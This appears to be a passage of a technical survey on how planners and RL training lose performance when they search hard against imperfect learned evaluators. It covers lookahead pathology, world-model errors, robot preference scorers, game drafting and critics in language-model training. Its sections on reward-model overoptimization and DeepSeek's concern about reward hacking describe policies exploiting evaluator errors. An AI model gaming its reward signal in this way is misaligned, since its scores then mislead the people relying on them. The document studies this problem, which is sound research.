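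For the best of 256 plans, s is √255, or about 16. An error spread of only 0.1 could therefore produce a difference of 1.6 between the estimated and true gains. This worst case occurs when the chosen plan is overrated and the others all share one lower error, so no smaller bound holds for every error of a given spread. Normally distributed errors would inflate the estimate for the best of 256 plans by at most about 2.8 standard deviations on average, so for ordinary noise the bound is more than five times too large.

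Subtracting σₑ · s from the estimated gain leaves the gain the planner can guarantee. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the error spread is 0.4.

| Choice among 256 plans | Distance s | Estimated gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best plan | 16.0 | 2.8 | −3.6 |
| A random one of the best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A random one of the best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
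| A random one of the best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The optimal weighting | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The optimal weighting gives each plan a weight of (score − c)/λ if its score exceeds a cutoff c, and zero otherwise. The *temperature* λ sets how hard the planner searches, with lower values meaning harder search, and c keeps the average weight at 1. Bakshi and Bose prove that the guarantee rises as λ falls until λ · s equals the error spread, and then declines. In the example, the best cutoff is about 0.54. Always taking the top plan gives a poor guarantee, which gets worse with more proposals because s grows as √N while the highest of N normally distributed scores grows much more slowly.

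If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no weighting can guarantee a gain, because the estimated gain is at most s times the spread of the scores and the possible loss of σₑ · s is at least that large. The safest choice is then not to search. After putting the true values on the scorer's scale, Bakshi and Bose show that this condition is equivalent to one about correlation, where a planner can certify a gain exactly when scores and true values are positively correlated across its proposals. Accuracy on other data is a poor substitute for measuring this correlation, and did not predict it in their simulated robot tasks.

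### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

A planner can also search harder by looking more moves ahead. In two-player games, *minimax* search explores to a fixed depth, scores the positions it reaches there with an evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. Deeper search made chess and checkers programs stronger, but Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, found an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. Most had expected deeper search to help in every game.

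Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that deeper search can lead to worse moves in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. Whoever moved last wins if that square is a 1. The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s left on the board. With up to seven moves left, deeper search tended to help. In longer games, it increasingly made the correct choice less likely, unless it almost reached the end. The count becomes much more accurate late in the game, so the deeper searches used better estimates but still chose worse moves.

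*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) traces the problem to positions where every move loses. Suppose there are two moves and the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. If both moves win, a one-move search misjudges the position only when both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If one move wins, the error rate is 9%. If both lose, a single wrong evaluation makes the position look winning, and the error rate is 19%. The search overrates lost positions because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Nau set the share of 1s in Pearl's game so that both players had a reasonable chance. About 38% of positions are then lost for the player to move, and looking one move ahead raises the average error from 10% to about 11.7%. The lookahead bound for control systems does not rule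 this out, because board games don't discount later results (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite.

Any game that both players can win has some pathological positions, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Zuckerman and colleagues report that a large study, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), found pathology more likely when there are many moves to choose from, when the evaluation function has few distinct values, and when neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In Pearl's game the squares are independent, so a player can't use one half of the board to predict the other. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead for several moves, and the evaluation errors of nearby positions are also similar. In endgames with a king and rook against a king, deeper search could make the evaluations less accurate but the decisions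 better, because the bias was nearly the same for every move and didn't change their order.

Chess games can also end at many different depths, so a search sometimes reaches a checkmate and gets an exact result instead of an estimate. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) tested whether this matters by running a game program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but this pathology disappeared with the one that recognised wins at various levels. In the 2010 study, between 5.5% and 9.2% of chess endgame positions were still pathological. Pathology is more common in route planning with limited lookahead. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical difficulty there, and one experiment found some pathology in over 90% of problems.

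Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, averages the values below a move instead of taking their maximum. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that a standard version can also show pathology. They generated artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that any move other than one designated good move gives up a won position. For each setting, they ran 500 games with budgets of 10 to 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, larger budgets led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

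More search can worsen the choice of move even with a perfect evaluator if the search explores too evenly. Suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. Right after the first move, the good option is a win and the bad one a loss, a gap of 100 percentage points. One level deeper, all the positions below the good move are wins, and half of those below the bad move are too. The gap halves at each level and is about 3 points after five levels. Because an even search tree consists mostly of its deepest positions, the averages for the two moves become almost equal.

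Chess looks vulnerable by this measure, because 40–50% of the positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But the rate varies during a game, and their proof requires much stronger exploration than their experiments used. They left open whether the problem occurs in real applications. AlphaZero's search is less vulnerable because it concentrates visits on the moves its policy and earlier simulations favour.

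### Values for situations that cannot happen

In these games, every position the search considered could really occur. A planner with a learned model may also have to score situations that could never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simple video game in which a ship loses 1 point for firing a bullet and earns 20 for hitting the centre of a target. The learned model predicts each pixel from a surrounding patch that is too small to show both the target and the bullet beneath it, so the model produces a garbled explosion that never appears in the game.

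Ordinary data can't determine what reward the garbled image should have, because a reward function could assign it any number and still be correct on every real screen. Talvitie tried a reward function that detected properly shaped explosions. It gave no reward for the garbled ones, so shooting had no predicted benefit and the planner played badly.

To fix this, Talvitie ran the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and labeled each imagined screen with the reward the game gave at that moment. The garbled explosion then earned 20 points, and in the best version the planner did about as well as with a perfect model. Talvitie also proves a bound for deterministic games in which the simulated actions don't depend on the screen. The average error in a plan's value is at most the discounted sum of the differences between real and imagined rewards, even if the imagined screens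 look wrong.

Impossible situations can also corrupt the values of real ones. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, studied Dyna, a method that trains a value function on both simulated and real experience. When the model predicts an unreachable state, the value function's estimate for it is arbitrary because no real experience has trained it there. Bootstrapping then carries that estimate into the value of the real state that came before it. The system can correct an overestimate of a real state by visiting it, but it can never visit an unreachable one. Aminmansour and colleagues instead ran the model backwards from states the system had visited, so that every training target ended in a real state. Their method worked with an imperfect model in an environment designed to expose the problem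 and in three standard ones, where earlier versions of Dyna failed.

Longer simulations give errors more time to build up. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) bounds this growth for models of networks, such as software tools that call one another. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds 0.01, the total can reach 0.26 after 10 steps and 17 after 32. If the multiplier is 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1. Like the other bounds, this one is a poor guide to typical errors. Of the seven network shapes that Song and Cai tested, the one with the highest estimated multiplier had the smallest median error after 32 steps.

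*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a flawed model can at least rank policies correctly. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the second does better in the real environment. If the planner can vary its action probabilities continuously, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every pair of policies correctly, or either the model or the environment ranks all policies equally. This is because, if the changes that most improve a policy in the model and in reality point in different directions, some small change improves it in one and worsens it in the other. The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner would find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee still holds.

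## How much do planners lose to evaluator errors in practice?

To measure what a planner loses to a faulty evaluator, researchers need the true scores of the plans it chose. Human judgments are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare pairs of answers written by a language model, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. They then optimised the language model's answers against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

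They optimised the answers by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors erode it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, β log d replaces βd. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because d grows so slowly with n that it rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2 over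 that range.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Since independent, normally distributed errors cannot make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

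Some later methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for true scores that are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K and the labels consist of M comparisons, the true gain cannot exceed

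σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise this ceiling. More labels raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, and log M explained 99.0%. These fits are too close to establish the exact form, but the peak clearly grew far more slowly than M or √M. Tests on the two larger reward models favoured the square root of log M when the labels had no noise.

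### Robots that plan against learned preferences

A language model picks an answer once, but a robot replans at every step, so a bad score can take it into situations where the next scores are worse. Bakshi and Bose measured how much simulated robots lose this way. Their planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and starts from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner adds random noise to the policy's plan to create 256 proposals, each 20 actions long, then scores them and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search sets the temperature of this weighting to 3, and hard search sets it to 0.01. In the main experiments, the planner predicted the result of each proposal with the exact simulator, so only the learned scorer could be wrong.

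The scorers learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded movement clips. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for each of two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Their choices matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other tasks, a robot arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. A program supplied up to 2,000 labels for each of these tasks, with noise added deliberately. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, watching the two clips side by side in random order. The table shows true returns, including those of the cloned policy with no planning.

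| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

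On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. The Hopper result is less clear because the return dropped from 575 to 396 even with the true reward. A 20-step plan doesn't look far enough ahead to keep the robot from falling later.

The drawer results with human labels were the worst. The cloned policy opened the drawer every time and gentle search opened it in all 20 runs, but hard search never did. In a recorded run, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data had never covered and stayed there.

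Harder search also lowered HalfCheetah's return, from 377 to 255, when the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements instead of an exact simulation. With a drawer scorer that worked from camera images, hard search opened the drawer in only 1 run of 10, an even worse result than with a scorer that had access to the exact state.

Search helped on the window task. Averaging the proposals regardless of score gave a return of 295, while hard search gave 375 to 392, depending on the number of labels.

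### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. Bakshi and Bose's drawer scorer trained on human labels got 97% of these comparisons right, the highest accuracy of any scorer they trained. But it led to the worst planning.

Part of the explanation is that the human labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the 245 pairs the labeller had decided, also ordered by true return, it never opened the drawer. Removing 55 pairs at random left the success rate at 6 in 10, so the damage came from losing the close comparisons, not from having fewer labels. A planner choosing among 256 variations on one plan has to make many close comparisons, and a test made up of easier ones is a poor guide to how well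 it will do.

The test clips also came from recorded behaviour, while the planner compares its own proposals. On the drawer task, the scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The Hopper scorer showed the opposite pattern, correlating with the true reward at 0.08 per step on the recorded data and 0.66 on the proposals.

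### Which remedies worked?

Bakshi and Bose compared several remedies under hard search or with an adjustable temperature. The bottom row of the table is for averaging all the proposals equally, without using the scores.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard search | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
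| Automatic temperature | 521 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Equal weights (no search) | 233 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |

The *cautious ensemble* uses five scorers trained on the same labels and subtracts one standard deviation of their scores from the average. It helped a lot on the drawer with synthetic labels, probably because the scorers disagreed about unfamiliar states, but it helped little elsewhere. Scorers trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and their disagreement understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

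The calibrated method is useful mainly for detecting when search would do harm. It sets the temperature from the guarantee that Bakshi and Bose proved for cautious search, which requires an estimate of the scorer's error. They estimated this error by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and counting how often the scorer's ranking matched theirs. The method opened the drawer in all 50 runs with each type of label, but on the drawer and the plate it did no better than equal weights. With the human-label scorer, it never used search. On Hopper it scored 539, against 418 for equal weights.

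Most of these calibration rankings used the true return, which a real robot would not have. When one of the researchers ranked the 100 pairs for a scorer trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings it opened in all 10, though the planner barely searched. Rankings can't reveal mistakes that the labeller shares with the evaluator, so the calibration needs an independent judge. Correcting for the many ties also raised the successes to 10 out of 10.

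New labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose used half of a 500-label budget on recorded clips, planned with the resulting scorer, and used the other half on clips of the planner's behaviour. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, which beat the cloned policy and roughly matched the result with 2,000 labels on recorded clips. Most of these averages come from only ten runs, and two people supplied all the human labels for the arm.

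### A game where unfamiliar choices did little harm

Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) studied an evaluator trained on far more data in *Searching Beyond the Data*. In the online game Heroes of the Storm, two teams of five take turns banning and picking characters (heroes) from a pool of 90 before a match begins. Segan and colleagues collected 1.94 million of these drafts and trained a network to predict the winner from the draft alone. It was right about 57% of the time, a large edge in a balanced game. A Monte Carlo tree search then used the network's predictions to pick heroes.

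The search often chose unfamiliar teams. Segan and colleagues called a team rare if it included three heroes who had appeared together fewer than 25 times in 3.73 million training teams. Of the search's teams, 63% were rare, compared with 5% of human teams. Most of these rare teams were only slightly unusual, though. In 70% of them, the least common trio had appeared between 10 and 24 times, and only one of the search's 17,200 teams contained a trio that was absent from the training data. The trio of Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro accounted for about a third of the rare teams.

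Segan and colleagues used 260,539 later games to check whether the network was less accurate on rare teams. They isolated the part of each prediction that depended on how well heroes work together, beyond their individual strength. About 92% of this predicted advantage appeared in the results for rare teams and 87% for common teams, a difference no larger than its standard error. They did find a winner's curse. The tenth of teams with the largest predicted advantage from teamwork won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, whether rare or common.

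Human players had chosen every team in this test, so it could not measure the network's accuracy on teams that only a search would pick. Segan and colleagues therefore built simulated worlds by fitting a statistical model of hero strengths and interactions to the real games and drawing many sets of values consistent with the data. In each world, every possible team had a known chance of winning. The search gained 1.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) when it used these true chances instead of the network's estimates, which measures how much it had lost to the network's errors.

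Forbidding rare trios reduced performance more, by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most settings. Even a search that used the true chances lost 3.0 points under the ban, because the ban removed good teams as well as bad ones. The ban would help in the main set of worlds only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than the network predicted. Based on the human games, this extra error is at most about 2 points.

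Training the search's policy under the ban reduced the loss caused by the ban from 2.6 points to 1.1, because the policy learned to draft well with the heroes still available. With this training and extra search at decision time, 99.7% of teams contained no rare trios. The teams measured 0.8 points stronger than those of the unrestricted policy, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.0.

These figures depend on how realistic the simulated worlds are. When Segan and colleagues refitted their statistical model to outcomes drawn from one of the worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time for human teams, but only 63–89% of the time for teams the search chose. The loss of 1.6 points is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

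### Does pessimism protect a planner?

*Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of records, so it can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. Many offline methods are therefore pessimistic. They lower the values of unfamiliar actions or avoid estimating them. This helps if the evaluator is less accurate where data is sparse and if avoiding its mistakes outweighs missing some good actions. Segan and colleagues tested four such methods on the hero drafts.

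| Method | Treatment of unfamiliar actions | Rare teams | True win probability compared with the search policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) | Lowers their values | 14% | −19.4 points |
| Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) | Never evaluates them | 23% | −18.6 points |
| Thresholded penalty | Lowers only values above a threshold | 66% | −12.8 points |
| Mildly Conservative Q-Learning (MCQ) | Trains their values towards those of familiar actions | 92% | Not measured |

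More than half of the teams that CQL and IQL drafted were exact copies of human teams, and both methods were far weaker than search. MCQ went outside the human data more often than search did, and 28% of its teams contained a trio that no human team had used. MCQ's average win probability, estimated by separate evaluation models, was about 45%, compared with 58% for the search policy.

Pessimism alone does not explain the 19-point gap, because the search policy had trained against simulated opponents, while the offline methods learned only from logged drafts. For a closer comparison, Segan and colleagues kept the search but made its scores pessimistic by averaging 20 networks and subtracting one or two standard deviations. This penalty did not keep the search near the data, since the share of rare teams stayed at 71–72% in a version without the usual rule on team roles. It did not make the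 search stronger either, as measured performance fell by 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

An ensemble can protect a planner only if its members disagree about the overrated plans. The members seem to have disagreed when the robot arm reached unfamiliar corners of its workspace. The drafting search stayed at the edge of its data, where networks trained on the same games may well agree.

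### Planning with learned world models

The robot and drafting evaluators scored plans whose consequences the planner knew or could simulate well. A planner that uses a learned model, often called a *world model*, can also be wrong about what a plan will do. Several recent world models turn camera images into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. The planner then scores a plan by the squared distance between the embedding it predicts for the end of the plan and the embedding of a picture of the goal, where lower scores are better.

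Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested such a planner on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner repeatedly adjusts a sequence of actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. Liu and colleagues saved 720 states and executed the plans after different numbers of updates, resetting the simulator each time. The first ten updates lowered the actual squared distance from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 updates it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the predicted and actual values nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

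They then tested whether the same world model could still rank plans. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight candidate plans from each of three sources.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and actual distance | Actual distance for the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to generate plans for the goal | 0.28 | 23.0 |

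The world model ranked plans from its own search no better than chance. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but the action chosen from them was worse because they were not aimed at the current goal. A planner therefore needs candidates that are useful as well as easy for the evaluator to compare.

Liu and colleagues built a planner that generates goal-directed plans and uses the world model to choose among them. This planner raised success in the maze from 67.6% to 78.7%, over 450 episodes for each method. Adding five small updates, with a penalty for moving away from the generated plan, raised success to 89.1% and still used 26 times less computation than the original planner. In a separate test with one world model, success fell from 94.7% with two updates to 90.7% with twenty.

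The cost function can fail even when the predictions are good. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), a planner in a simple two-room environment reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The predictions were still informative at 75 steps. But the distance between embeddings stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart, and it shrank beyond about 120, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal.

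Singh replaced this cost function with a network that estimates how many steps separate two images. With the same world model, the planner then reached 98% of the distant goals. The network's estimates also reflected the wall between the rooms. They were on average 24% higher for a point on the other side of the wall than for an equally distant point in the same room.

The learned cost did much worse on a second world model, whose one-step prediction error was 3.5 times larger. Singh had trained the cost on real images, but the planner applied it to imagined states. The cost's error was 74% higher on imagined states than on real ones, whereas with the more accurate world model it was only 3% higher. Including imagined states in the training cut the increase to 11%, but the planner still reached only 34% of the distant goals. It reached 70% with a simpler cost that estimates position with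 a linear formula. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes in one environment, with one training run per world model.

A world model's average prediction error is a poor guide to how well a planner can use the model. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six variables, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect the decision, and six others, such as the position of a distracting object, don't. Wang and colleagues added noise to chosen variables in an exact model's predictions. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had noise in the irrelevant variables and 37% of the time with the one that had noise mostly in the relevant ones.

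Searching up to four moves ahead instead of one made errors in the relevant variables more harmful, while errors in the irrelevant ones did no harm at any depth. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant variables. In *VPFlow* (2026), a maze agent likewise reached its goal despite large errors in the predicted embeddings, because the predicted values stayed accurate.

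Only seven of the 55 models were trained networks, and neither measure ranked those seven reliably. The other 48 contained artificial noise. The network with the smallest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted away from its training data over several steps. Another network, trained on random moves, had rarely seen the agent pick up the key. It predicted that the agent would not be carrying the key afterwards, so every plan through the door appeared to fail and the agent never succeeded. Picking up the key was so rare in the data that this error barely affected the averages.

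*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) reports a small test of extra planning on a task in which a robot pushes a block into position. Chen replayed the first ten commands of each attempt, then allowed 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next plan and 8 for every later one. Across 16 cases, made up of eight scenes with two world models each, the planner succeeded in 9 with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. All the changes occurred in one scene. There, using 12 updates instead of 4 lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 with one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other, but turned success into failure both times. The extra updates didn't turn any failure into a success, though one scene is too little evidence to estimate how often they cause harm.

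### When are the losses large?

No experiment varied all the relevant conditions separately, and a robot's return can't be compared directly with a percentage point of win probability. But in all the cases with large losses, the evaluator ranked the planner's own proposals badly. Errors that affect all the proposals equally do much less harm, which may be why TD-MPC2's planner improved on its policy despite severe overestimates.

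More labels can improve the ranking, but the number needed varies by task. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, harder search began to help on the drawer task, raising the return from 899 to 948. On the plate task, hard search with 2,000 labels had a return of 319, compared with 977 for gentle search. Bakshi and Bose estimate that the drawer task needed about 1,200 labels before search started to help.

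A large dataset also doesn't protect a planner if the evaluator uses the data badly. Segan and colleagues trained a second version of their network on the same number of real games, but with a common statistical mistake. Some of its inputs were win rates that included the result of the game it was learning to predict. This made the network overconfident, and search then raised the network's own score while separate evaluation models gave the teams worse scores.

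Unfamiliar plans are a warning sign of losses, but not a reliable one. The drafting search stayed close to combinations people had tried, and its losses were small. On the window task, most states were outside the labelled data even without search, yet searching still helped. One reason is that the task tolerated noise. Random changes to the cloned policy's plan lowered the true return by only about 0.33 standard deviations, and choosing by score recovered 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, the changes lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the scorers recovered only part of that.

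How much a planner loses also depends on how many decisions it makes. When Bakshi and Bose tested single decisions at 2,042 states, ordinary hard search gained more on average than the most cautious rule in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. The robot arm replans up to 150 times in an episode, so it has many more chances to reach a state where the scorer is badly wrong than a drafter, which makes eight choices before a match.

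## If the outcome can be checked, what does a learned evaluator add?

When a maths problem has a known answer or a program has a good set of tests, an exact check can decide whether an attempt succeeded. But a language model may write thousands of tokens (word fragments) before the check returns a single 0 or 1. Working out which of those tokens helped or hurt is the *credit assignment* problem, and a learned evaluator can help with it even when it has no part in defining success.

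### Spreading one result over many steps

Most of these training methods change the probability of each action in proportion to its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better things went after the action than expected. The methods differ mainly in where the expectation comes from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in early work on language models, uses a critic V that estimates the chance of success at every token. Without discounting, the surprise at step t is

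δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where the reward rₜ is zero until the final check. The advantage is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, and the designers choose λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a step gets credit only for the change it makes to the critic's estimate. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, which leaves the final result minus V(sₜ). PPO also removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update.

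Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps most of PPO but drops the critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the other attempts supply the expectation. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of four attempts are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If only one attempt had been correct, it would have had an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure −0.58. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

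Suppose one of the failed attempts begins with a good choice of method, followed by an algebra mistake and a wrong final answer. A critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 initially, 0.7 after the choice of method and 0.1 after the mistake.

| Step | GRPO | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good choice of method | −1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Slip in the algebra | −1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Wrong final answer | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

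GRPO discourages the good choice as strongly as the slip. Good methods appear more often in successes than in failures, so this error averages out, but only over many attempts. PPO with λ = 0 assigns credit correctly from a single attempt if the critic's estimates are accurate. If the critic had wrongly estimated 0.3 after the first step, PPO would have discouraged the good choice.

At λ = 1 the critic is only a *baseline*, a number b(s) subtracted from the result, so its errors add noise to the update but no bias. The baseline's average contribution to the update is b(s) times the gradient of Σₐ π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

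Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, identify a further weakness of GRPO in long tasks. It compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, even when the agent is one click from finishing. They keep GRPO's signal and add a second one. The model is given the successful final state and scores each action by how probable it looks in hindsight, and actions with above-average scores get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 66.1% to 73.8% on a simulated shopping site and from 77.6% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks. The score measures contribution only roughly, since an obvious action looks probable whether or not it mattered.

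### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores and tree search

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and used rules to check the model's answers to maths and coding problems. In the January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers also described two approaches that had failed.

One was a *process reward model*, a learned evaluator that scores each step of a solution. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling could not keep up with the scale of training. They also expected the evaluator to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it to prevent this would have used more computing power and complicated the process.

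*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with labeling steps automatically. The usual method runs many continuations from a step and counts the step as good if some of them reach the right answer. This takes a lot of computation, and a wrong step may be labeled good because the model can recover from a mistake.

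The other failed approach was a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. The researchers split answers into steps, searched over them with the help of a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so they capped the number of branches at each point, and the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step but was hard to train well, so the researchers could not reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of self-improvement.

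The researchers still considered step scores useful for ranking finished answers and for guiding a search after training. They also said their failures did not prove the methods unworkable. Even so, most open-source developers abandoned critics after R1. According to Wei and colleagues, the developers cited memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

### The return of critics in 2026

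In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that critics were unreliable partly because they had to produce each estimate in a single pass through the network. The network's fixed number of layers limits how many computations a pass can do in sequence. They cite artificial tasks in which computing the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Complexity theorists widely believe that a single pass cannot solve the hardest of these problems, but a network that writes out intermediate steps can. This worst-case argument doesn't show that the values of partial maths solutions are that hard to compute.

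To test this, Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would succeed from a given partial solution, and repeated each setup ten times. Ordinary critics' errors hardly changed with size and varied widely between runs. *Generative critics*, which reason in writing and then give a score from 0 to 10, had lower errors at every size and improved with size. Their training reward is 1 − (r − v̂)², where r is the checked result and v̂ is the critic's estimate, so it penalises squared error as AlphaZero's training does.

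A critic also has to account for which model will finish the solution, because value depends on the policy. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not trained on the results of the model it was judging, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic with 8 billion parameters. In a test by Shan and colleagues, the generative critic picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and the 12.5% expected from random choice.

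Better estimates led to modest gains in training. Averaged over six sets of maths problems, the model's final accuracy was 50.2% with GRPO, 50.4% with an ordinary pretrained critic and 51.9% with the generative critic. Most of the improvement came from two of the six. Each iteration with the generative critic takes about 2.1 times as much computing as one with standard PPO. Shan and colleagues compared the methods by training steps, so it's unclear how GRPO would have done with the same amount of computing.

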